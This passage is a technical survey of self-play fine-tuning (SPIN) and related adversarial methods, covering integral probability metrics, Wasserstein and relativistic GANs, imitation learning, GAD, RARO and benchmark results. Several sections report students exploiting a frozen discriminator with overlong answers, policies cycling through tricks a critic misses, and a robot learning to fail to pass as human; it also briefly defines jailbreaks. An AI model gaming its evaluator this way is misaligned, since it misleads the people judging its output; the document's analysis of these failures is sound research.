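The Wasserstein-1 distance does take closeness into account, but it needs a distance between individual samples. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. The largest difference between the averages of such a function under the two distributions is the Wasserstein-1 distance. It equals the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it is moved. In the example, 0.3 of the probability has to be moved a distance $d$, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is $0.3d$.

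Maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. In this example, each sample has similarity 1 to itself. The unit ball consists of functions that cannot change much between similar samples. As the similarity $s$ between the two responses approaches 1, these functions take nearly the same value on both, and the discrepancy goes to zero.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the value in the last row of the table, where all functions are allowed, is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when they differ. They call the result trivial and useless in practice.

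### Why a Wasserstein GAN restrains its discriminator

IPMs entered adversarial training because of a gradient problem in the original GAN. Its fully trained discriminator measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated samples, which reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ whenever the two sets do not overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with points spread along two parallel lines. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ at any separation and drops to zero only when the lines coincide, so a generator placed on the wrong line gets no information about which way to move. The Wasserstein-1 distance equals the separation, so it shrinks as the generator gets closer.

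A Wasserstein GAN estimates this distance with a network called a critic, which it trains to maximize the average score of real images minus that of generated ones. Without a constraint on the critic, this objective has no maximum, because a critic that gives real images a higher average score can double the gap by doubling its outputs, without distinguishing the two sets any better.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. This makes the critic $K$-Lipschitz for some constant $K$, meaning that it rises at most $K$ times as fast as a 1-Lipschitz function, so it estimates the distance up to an unknown factor. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A loose limit makes the critic slow to train, while a tight one can make the gradients vanish. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*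 (2017) points out that the clipped networks are also only some of the $K$-Lipschitz functions, so they may not include the best critic. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still describes clipping as needing little computation but liable to reduce a model's capacity.

In return, the critic can safely train close to its optimum. Arjovsky and colleagues updated it five times for each generator update and found that its loss tracked the quality of the generated images during training. The loss could track quality because the constraint on the critic stayed the same throughout.

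### What the linear loss measures

SPIN has no counterpart to the clipping. Its scoring function is a log-ratio reward, $f=\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, and putting this into the linear objective shows what maximizing the gap would do. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[f]=\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_t)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_\theta)\Big]$$

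The first two terms come from writing $\log(p_\theta/p_t)$ as $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)-\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_\theta)$ and averaging over the expert responses. The third is the negative of the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_t)$ over the rollouts.

Only the last two terms change during a round. The second is the SFT objective, which trains the policy to make the expert responses more probable. The third rewards the policy for making the old model's responses improbable, and it has no upper limit.

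If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the first term is zero and the other two cancel, so the gap is zero for every policy. If the distributions differ, the model gives at least one response more often than the experts do. Pushing the policy's probability of that response towards zero sends the gap to infinity. For an unrestricted policy, the supremum is therefore zero or infinite, as in the last row of the table.

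The match with that row is exact. As with the reward functions in DPO, every bounded scoring function equals some policy's log-ratio reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the gap, so allowing every policy amounts to allowing all bounded functions, with no common limit on their size. The metric therefore shows only whether two distributions are equal.

In the two-response example, with $\lambda=1$, the linear gap and the logistic loss develop as follows when the policy gives more and more probability to the first response:

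| $p_\theta(y_1)$ | Linear gap | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.597 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.811 |
| 0.9999 | 2.76 | 1.268 |

The experts give this response 80% of the time, and the logistic loss is lowest when the policy does the same. The linear gap keeps growing as the policy's probability rises past 0.8, even though the policy is then moving away from the experts. At 0.99, the term $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_\theta)$ contributes 1.61, more than the whole gap.

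Although Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss for being unbounded, their Theorem 5.2 covers it. This is possible because the theorem is only about where training can stop. With a linear loss, training can stop at a model that matches the experts, but a round that starts from any other model has no exact solution.

In practice, rounds are short and the gap stays finite, but its size then depends on how far training has moved the weights. A large gap can mean that the model was far from the experts or that training ran longer. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average reward gap as a proxy for the distance between model and experts when it adjusts its own self-play loss between rounds, and this ambiguity complicates that use.

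### A different class in every round

An IPM uses the same class of functions for every pair of distributions. SPIN's class $\mathcal F_t$ contains the log-ratios of representable policies to $p_t$, so it depends on one of the two distributions being compared and changes whenever the model does.

The change in reference policy between rounds would not matter if policies were unrestricted, since the class would contain every function, up to constants, in every round. But an actual network can represent only some policies. A scoring function that corresponds to one of these policies in round 1 requires a different policy in round 2, because the reference has changed, and the network may be unable to represent it. Values from different rounds are therefore not on a common scale, whereas critic losses in a Wasserstein GAN approximately are. Swapping the expert and model distributions would also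 change the class, so the result need not be symmetric. The class may also contain $f$ without containing $-f$.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also cites IPMs as the motivation for its variant of SPIN, but it scores a response by $\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, without dividing by a reference model. Its function class is therefore the same in every round. The class is still unbounded, because the log-probability of a rollout can be arbitrarily negative, so a linear loss would lead to the same zero-or-infinity problem. This variant also uses a nonlinear loss.

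### What the logistic loss measures

For the loss that SPIN does use, the best scoring function is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus any function of the prompt, as in the derivation of Theorem 5.4. In the appendix to their paper, Chen and colleagues also worked out the loss that this function achieves. For a single prompt, it is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big]=\log 2-\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}}\times p_t\,\big\|\,p_t\times p_{\text{data}}\big)$$

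The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The distributions in the formula are over ordered pairs of responses. In $p_{\text{data}}\times p_t$ the expert's response comes first and the model's second, and in $p_t\times p_{\text{data}}$ the order is reversed. (The paper's written definitions of the two products make them identical, which would make the divergence zero. The integrals in the proof use the correct, reversed order.)

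The formula can be understood through a classifier that receives an expert response and a rollout in random order and must predict which is which. Before the responses are observed, the uncertainty about their order is $\log 2$, the same as for a fair coin flip. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information that the pair gives about its order, and the minimum loss is the uncertainty that remains.

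In the two-response example, the two responses in a pair are identical half the time, and such a pair reveals nothing. In 40% of pairs the expert gave $y_1$ and the model $y_2$, and in 10% it was the other way round. The best margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $\log(0.4/0.1)=\log 4$. The loss is then

$$0.5\log 2+0.4\log 1.25+0.1\log 5\approx 0.597$$

and the divergence is $0.693-0.597=0.096$. The three objectives thus give very different answers for the same pair of distributions. The linear gap grows without bound, functions limited to values between −1 and 1 give 0.6, and the logistic loss has a minimum of 0.597. (The last two numbers are close only by coincidence. The first is a distance and the second is $\log 2$ minus a divergence.)

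A small change to the example shows that this divergence is not an IPM. An IPM depends only on the difference between the two distributions. Changing them to $(0.95,\,0.05)$ and $(0.65,\,0.35)$ leaves that difference at $(0.3,\,-0.3)$, so every IPM keeps its value. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the ordered pairs rises from 0.096 to 0.143, so no rescaling of an IPM could reproduce it.

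The KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences are φ-divergences, also called f-divergences, which average a convex function of the probability ratio $P/Q$. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved more generally that, apart from trivial cases, the only φ-divergence that is also an IPM is total variation, up to a constant factor.

Later papers on self-play mostly describe SPIN in terms of f-divergences, though they disagree on which one. Li and colleagues connect the linear version with total variation, provided the reward is bounded, and the logistic version with KL. Liao and colleagues also assign SPIN to the KL family. But the KL objective they write down is $-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]+\log\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]$ with $r=\log(p_\theta/p_t)$. For a policy whose probabilities sum to one, the second term is $\log 1=0$, which leaves the SFT loss plus a constant. An exact KL objective of this kind would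 make the rollouts irrelevant, so the KL label fits SPIN loosely at best. *f-Divergence Self-Play for Tabular Anomaly Detection via Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the f-divergence framework, in a method for finding unusual rows in tables.

The Jensen–Shannon result is exact, but the training loss does not reliably measure the divergence. A flexible enough model can separate every pair it trains on, so the training loss can approach zero even if the model and the experts have the same distribution. Under the formula, a loss of zero would mean that the two never produce the same response. Pairs left out of training are more informative. No scoring function can have an expected loss below the minimum, so $\log 2$ minus the average loss on enough unseen pairs estimates a lower bound on the divergence. If a trained scorer does no better than $\log 2$ on these pairs, the model may match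 the experts, or the scorer may be weak.

### The start of a round

There is one stage of training at which the IPM description does hold. At the beginning of a round, all margins are zero, and for a small margin $z$ the logistic loss is approximately

$$\ell(z)\approx\log 2-\frac{z}{2}$$

Lowering the loss is then the same as raising the linear gap. The approximation is good up to margins of around 0.5, where the weight on a pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. With $\lambda=0.1$, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a change of 5 in the log-probability of the expert response relative to the rollout.

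Over such a short stretch the functions are also limited in size. Suppose the weights can move no further than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from $\theta_t$. The scoring function is then approximately linear in the movement:

$$f(x,y)\approx\lambda\,(\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$$

These functions form a kernel ball, so the largest gap in expected value that any of them gives between the two distributions is a maximum mean discrepancy. Under this kernel, two responses are similar if a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. The network thus provides a measure of similarity between responses, which the unrestricted objective lacks. The kernel depends on $\theta_t$, so it still changes from round to round.

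The size of this discrepancy is revealing:

$$\lambda\varepsilon\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_t}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_t}\big]\Big\|=\lambda\varepsilon\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_t}\big]\Big\|$$

The average over the model's own responses drops out because their probabilities always sum to one, so raising some must lower others by the same total. Only the length of the SFT gradient remains. Averaged over all possible rollouts, the gradient at the start of a SPIN round points in the same direction as the SFT gradient. The rollouts affect the average direction only once the policy has moved away from $p_t$, or if some of them come from an older model, as in the later rounds of Chen and colleagues' experiments. SPIN therefore differs least from SFT at the stage where it maximizes an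 IPM.

### The relativistic GAN

SPIN's loss has a closer relative among GANs than the Wasserstein version. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, trained a critic $C$ on pairs of one real image $x_r$ and one generated image $x_f$, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x_r)-C(x_f)\big)\big]$$

The relativistic GAN discriminator's loss has the same form as SPIN's objective before the function class is chosen. The discriminator estimates the probability that the real image is more realistic than the generated one. An ordinary discriminator scores each image alone, and a successful generator can make it classify every image as real, even though half are generated. In a relativistic GAN, the estimated probability falls as the generated images improve, and it is one half when the two images look equally real. SPIN's loss behaves similarly and equals $\log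 2$ when the model matches the experts.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also showed that GANs based on IPMs are the special case in which the loss is linear in the score difference. Real and generated images then contribute to the critic's gradient with equal weight. The logistic version keeps the two weights equal within each pair but reduces both when the critic already ranks the pair correctly.

Chen and colleagues cite this work in their appendix, where they say their objective is similar to that of the relativistic GAN and reduces to the IPM framework of the Wasserstein GAN if the loss is linear. This is more accurate than the phrase about maximizing the IPM, but it leaves out the Lipschitz constraint, without which the linear case is degenerate. They also note that their function class and training procedure are different. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, relativistic GANs were more stable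 than standard ones and produced better images, but this is weak evidence about SPIN because SPIN has no separate critic.

### In what sense the training is adversarial

In a GAN, the two networks update in turn, often every few steps, so each trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Each SPIN round instead freezes the opponent and generates its responses before training begins, so fitting the scoring function is ordinary classification on a fixed dataset. The adversarial element is in the sequence of rounds, since each new scorer is trained against responses from the model that the previous scorer became.

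SPIN's opponent also updates differently from a GAN's generator. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient, and its best reply to a fixed discriminator would be to produce only the highest-scoring samples, which is one explanation of why GANs lose variety. SPIN's opponent maximizes the score minus a KL penalty, so its best reply is to reweight the responses of $p_t$ rather than drop all but a few. Copying the trained scorer's weights gives exactly this reply, even if training stopped well short of the optimum. However, the copy also carries over the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer has learned to favor responses that open with a disclaimer, the next model produces more of them, whether or not the disclaimer is appropriate.

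"Adversarial training" also has an older and more common meaning in AI safety, which is training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. For an image classifier, these may be images with changes too small for a person to notice. For a language model, they include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. The two ideas share some mathematics, since a Lipschitz bound also limits how much a small change in the input can alter a network's output. But in the safety sense, the adversary chooses the input, and the aim is for the model to behave well despite it. SPIN takes its prompts unchanged from an ordinary dataset, and its adversary only supplies answers to them. Its loss therefore gives no reason to expect better resistance to hostile prompts, unless the expert responses happen to demonstrate it.

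## Imitation learning with a separate discriminator

SPIN builds its discriminator from two copies of the language model. Imitation learning, which trains agents on demonstrations instead of rewards, more often uses a separate discriminator. In adversarial imitation learning, a reward player picks a reward function that scores the experts' behavior above the learner's, and a policy player trains the learner to maximize that reward. The two players alternate until no reward function can distinguish the learner's behavior from the experts'.

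### Matching the experts under every possible reward

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016 for control tasks such as making a simulated robot walk. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Li and colleagues summarize GAIL as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert and the policy. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) removed the second network by training a single function that determines both the reward and the policy. It minimizes a χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two distributions. SPIN similarly needs no second network, since its log-ratio reward also determines a policy.

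Swamy and colleagues explained in a 2021 paper on moment matching why a learner should worry about many reward functions at once. Nobody knows the true reward $r_{\text{true}}$, but suppose it belongs to some class $\mathcal F$. Then the learner's shortfall can be no larger than the worst case over the class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_{\text{true}}]\;\le\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]\Big)$$

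The right-hand side is an IPM. In the earlier two-response example, it equals 0.6 for rewards between −1 and 1, so the model can be at most 0.6 worse than the experts, whichever of these rewards is the true one. As with SPIN's linear loss, the bound on rewards is useless unless the reward class limits their size.

The same paper covers tasks with many steps. If a learner only copies the expert's choices in situations the expert reached, its errors can grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake leads to situations it never trained on. Matching rewards on the learner's own behavior makes the growth linear. The argument also applies to text, because SFT trains a model to continue expert text, but the model has to continue its own text when it is used.

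### One objective for SPIN and its relatives

Li and colleagues fit self-play fine-tuning into this framework. For a single prompt, their objective is

$$\max_r\min_p\;h\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]\big)-\psi(r)$$

The link function $h$ is increasing and is either $h(z)=z$ or the negative logistic loss, $h(z)=-\log(1+e^{-z})$. The regularizer $\psi$ penalizes or forbids some reward functions. For example, to cap rewards, $\psi$ is zero when they lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and infinite otherwise.

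Solving both problems at once is hard, so the practical version alternates between them:

$$r_t=\arg\max_r\;h\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r]\big)-\psi(r)-\zeta D_f(r,r_{t-1})$$

$$p_{t+1}=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_t]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

The term $D_f$ is a Bregman divergence, such as squared distance. Weighted by $\zeta$, it penalizes large changes in the reward between rounds. SPIN has no such term. The policy step is the same as the opponent's step in SPIN, so it has the same closed-form solution.

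The framework also covers methods that learn from a judge instead of expert responses. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) use a judge's estimates of how often one response would beat another. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on newly judged pairs.

| Method | Learns from | Link | Regularizer | Distance, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
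| SPIN | Expert responses | Logistic | Cap on rewards | KL |
| SPIN, linear version | Expert responses | Linear | Cap on rewards | Total variation |
| Iterative DPO | A judge | Logistic | Cap on rewards | KL |
| SPPO, INPO | A judge | Linear | Squared rewards on good and bad responses | Mixed χ² |
| GAIL | Expert actions | Linear | A logarithmic penalty | Jensen–Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | Expert actions | Linear | Squared rewards on expert data | χ² |

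"Mixed" means that the divergence compares the experts with an equal blend of experts and model, which keeps it finite.

SPPO fits the scheme if the weights are changed. A response that beats the current model's other responses with probability $w$ counts as a good example with weight $w$ and as a bad one with weight $1-w$. The squared penalty stops the reward from growing without limit, and the optimal reward is $w-\tfrac12$, so a response that wins 70% of the time gets a reward of 0.2.

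Iterative DPO fits the imitation-learning description less well. Li and colleagues describe it as imitating the policy $p^*\propto e^{r^*}$, where $r^*$ is the reward behind the judge's preferences. But each exact round multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r^*/\lambda}$, so the model can move past $p^*$. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the model starts at 50% each, and $\lambda=1$, then after one round the model gives the better response 73% of the time, which matches $p^*$. After the next two rounds it does so 88% and 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also assume in their proof that no policy earns more reward than $p^*$, which would be true only if $p^*$ always gave the best response. SPIN can settle at the expert distribution because its best scoring function becomes flat there. If the judge's preferences are fixed, iterative DPO does not settle at $p^*$ in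 this way.

### Why the table assigns KL to SPIN

The two versions of SPIN in the table share a regularizer and differ only in the link. Under the min-max objective, that difference is no reason for them to minimize different distances. The link acts on the gap after averaging, and $h$ increases with the gap, so for a single prompt the same reward function is optimal under both links. SPIN's actual loss applies the logistic function to each pair before averaging, which changes the optimum.

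Li and colleagues instead arrive at KL through the two-step procedure, relying on their guarantee that each exact round with $\lambda\ge1$ shrinks the forward KL. That makes KL a good measure of progress, but other distances shrink as well. In the earlier three-response example with $\lambda=2$, the first round also cuts the reverse KL from 0.50 to 0.15 and total variation from 0.80 to 0.49. The exact Jensen–Shannon result concerns the lowest loss achievable within one round, so it does not conflict with KL falling from round to round.

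### How much the convergence bound guarantees

The main theorem of Li and colleagues limits how far the two players can be from equilibrium after $K$ rounds. Write $J(p,r)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of the models and rewards from all rounds. The theorem bounds the duality gap:

$$\max_r J(\bar p,r)-\min_p J(p,\bar r)\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K}\right)$$

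The first term on the left is the worst-case shortfall from moment matching, applied to the averaged model. The second term, with its minus sign, measures how far some policy could outscore the experts under the averaged reward. Neither part can be negative, so a small gap means that both are small. On the right:

- $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward allowed.
- $D$ is the largest value of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p)$ for any policy the model can represent.
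- $B$ is the largest Bregman divergence between the true reward and any allowed reward, divided by $R_{\max}^2$.
- $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor.

Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound is also very loose for language models. Suppose $R_{\max}=1$ and $D=100$, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.5 per token over 200 tokens. The proof then bounds the policy player's contribution by $(DR_{\max}^2/2+1)/\sqrt K = 51/\sqrt K$. Rewards between −1 and 1 already limit this contribution to 2, so the bound is uninformative before about 650 rounds, and the original SPIN experiments ran only four.

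The bound is loose partly because the proof sets $\lambda=\sqrt K/D$. With $\lambda=R_{\max}\sqrt{K/(2D)}$, the policy's contribution falls to $R_{\max}\sqrt{2D/K}$, and 50 rounds would be enough. The contribution then grows only in proportion to $R_{\max}$. The gap itself is measured in units of reward and scales the same way, so a lower cap on rewards would not by itself bring the model closer to the experts. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that the factor $R_{\max}^2$ in the theorem is a reason to prefer losses with bounded rewards, including their own, SPIF.

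The theorem also requires conditions that SPIN does not meet. It requires a linear link, but SPIN uses a logistic one. It requires rewards within $\pm R_{\max}$, but SPIN does not bound the log-ratio. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the expert distribution exactly and the reward class contains the true reward. This assumption probably fails when a small model imitates a much larger one.

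Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee covers the average of all rounds, while developers use the last model. Using the average would mean keeping every round's model and picking one at random for each prompt. The last model can differ greatly from this average. In the three-response example, exact SPIN rounds with $\lambda=0.5$ alternate between two distributions, neither of which is close to the experts' (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their average, (0.31, 0.20, 0.49), is fairly close.

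### Generative adversarial distillation

Other methods train an explicit discriminator alongside the language model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a small "student" model to imitate a proprietary "teacher" model when only the teacher's text is available. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that gives each response a score. It trains on pairs of teacher and student responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same loss as in a relativistic GAN. Training the discriminator with an ordinary loss, computed on each response separately, produced worse students.

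The student first goes through one pass of SFT, and the discriminator gets matching preparation. Both networks then update at every step. The student trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the discriminator's ideal score equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a function of the prompt, as in SPIN. A policy-gradient step that raises this score on the student's own responses lowers the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_{\text{data}})$, whereas a SPIN round starts in the direction of the SFT gradient, which lowers the forward KL. This fits a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, in which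 a student with a single peak imitated a teacher with several. The student spread over all the peaks under SFT but concentrated on the reachable ones under GAD.

In the main experiments, the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, supplied about 200,000 responses, and GPT-4o scored the students against its own reference answers, with 50 meaning parity. On held-out prompts from the same source, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. On Dolly, an instruction set from a different source, SFT lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2 and GAD raised it to 50.4. Human raters also mostly preferred GAD's answers. Length may explain some of the gain. On the held-out prompts, answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, 319 after SFT and 329 for the teacher, so SFT matched the teacher's length more closely.

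Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on two student models, using three other judges. GAD's average lead over SFT was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and between 1.1 and 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage seems real but small, and for Qwen it depends heavily on the judge.

The clearest evidence for updating the discriminator throughout training comes from an experiment by Chi and colleagues. They trained a discriminator on the SFT student's responses, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept updating, they saw no such behavior over thousands of steps.

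A live discriminator that trains only on the latest responses may stop detecting mistakes that the student no longer makes but could make again. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps, which raised the average scores by another 1.0 to 2.0 points. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times. These old rollouts affect only the discriminator, whereas SPIN's later rounds reuse old rollouts in the policy's own loss.

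### A critic that reasons

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids a limitation of the log-ratio by using a discriminator, which needs only the answer. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but demonstrations often contain only the answer. The probability of an expert answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. That sum is impossible to compute, so neither SFT nor SPIN can train on the probability directly.

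RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) uses GRPO to train one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reasons about an expert answer and a policy answer, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, and the policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer. On the math tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%, so once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the policy's reward doesn't depend on random guesses.

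The comparison included a method closely related to SPIN, labelled "iterative DPO". It started from the SFT model and ran for three rounds. Each round used the expert answer as the chosen response and one new rollout per question as the rejected response. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

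| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SPIN-like DPO, best round | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the expert answer's probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

These results do not show that a discriminator is a better training signal than a log-ratio, because RARO's model also learned to reason at length. On Countdown, the SFT model scored 40.7% at every token limit, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 61.3% with 4,096. The method in the third row of the table is a fairer comparison, because it also lets the model reason before answering and rewards reasoning that makes the expert answer more probable. RARO beat it on all three tasks.

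The critic is also useful for selecting answers after training. When the 7B model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic selected one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 68.4%.

RARO depends on several stabilizing measures. With the 1.5B model on DeepMath, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Without a store of old answers for the critic to train on, accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as SFT, because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. When the critic did not reason before judging, it output a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9%. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with every measure.

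### What a live discriminator costs

SPIN never searches for responses that the scorer overrates, because it gets its next policy by copying the scorer's weights. GAD and RARO do search for such responses, so their discriminators have to keep adapting. They also need new responses at every step, whereas SPIN needs them only once per round. Training GAD's 14B student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Cai and colleagues used 32 H100s for their 7B model, four times as many as for their DPO runs.

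For ordinary chat data, this extra computation may be unnecessary. *SODA* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested what amounts to a single SPIN round with older rollouts. It sampled one response per prompt from the student before any training, ran SFT briefly, and then used DPO to favor the teacher's responses over the stored ones. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD, and used 27% less memory. However, the GAD scores came from the GAD paper, and small differences in setup could account for a gap of that size. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the simpler method matches GAD in about a tenth of the training time than that it outperforms GAD.

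### Learning to be indistinguishable from a person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar game as a route to safe AI before language models made such training practical. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the game and refers to GANs as a recent idea. A person and an AI system perform the same task, and an evaluator guesses which is which. The AI is trained only to pass for the person.

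Plain imitation can teach a learner to copy a human's failures when it can't copy the human's successes. Arbital's *Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks. The human teacher succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail just as a human does. An evaluator would recognize every slow success as the robot's. If the robot always failed, about 5% of the failures the evaluator saw would be human (0.05 out of 1.05), so a robot rewarded for passing as human would learn to fail.

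Christiano's remedy is for the person to imitate the AI too, in this case by stacking slowly, while still always completing the task. The AI can then learn any task that it and the person can do in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart. SPIN, GAD and RARO lack this step, because their expert responses are a fixed dataset. Christiano also expected the evaluator and the AI to need roughly equal ability, as the two networks in a GAN do. A result from GAD is consistent with this, since replacing the 3B student's discriminator with a 7B one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

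The argument for safety is that the AI optimizes only for being mistaken for a person, not for an outcome in the world, and the person decides how to do the task. Since people very rarely do anything catastrophic, a catastrophic action would reveal the AI, provided that the evaluator can recognize one. The frozen GAD discriminator is a harmless example of that condition failing, because it rewarded the student for long answers that the teacher would never give. Continued training fixed this because the teacher's responses showed that the long answers were wrong. It would not help with a harmful response that the evaluator can't distinguish from a person's.

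## Measured gains over supervised fine-tuning and the limit set by the expert data

SPIN and SFT learn from the same demonstrations, so SPIN's gain over SFT measures how much the rollouts contribute. That gain was large in the first experiments, in 2024, and much smaller in some later ones.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues scored their models on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The benchmarks are GSM8K, which tests math; ARC and MMLU, which consist of exam questions; HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense; and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception.

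| Training | Average | ARC | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 58.14 | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, 1 round | 60.80 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 62.12 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 |
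| SPIN, 3 rounds | 62.97 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds | 63.16 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 labelled pairs | 61.31 | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds, then DPO | 64.05 | 66.47 | 60.07 | 78.06 | 37.98 | 86.17 | 59.68 |

The four rounds added 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points to the average. Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching a limit. The lower learning rate in the last two rounds and the much larger $\lambda$ in the fourth may partly explain why the gains shrank.

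Scores rose by 12.2 points on GSM8K and 11.2 on TruthfulQA, which together account for almost four fifths of the total gain. The score on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, fell by 0.9. SPIN probably changed how the model used its existing knowledge more than it added new knowledge, which makes sense because the model had already trained on the same answers.

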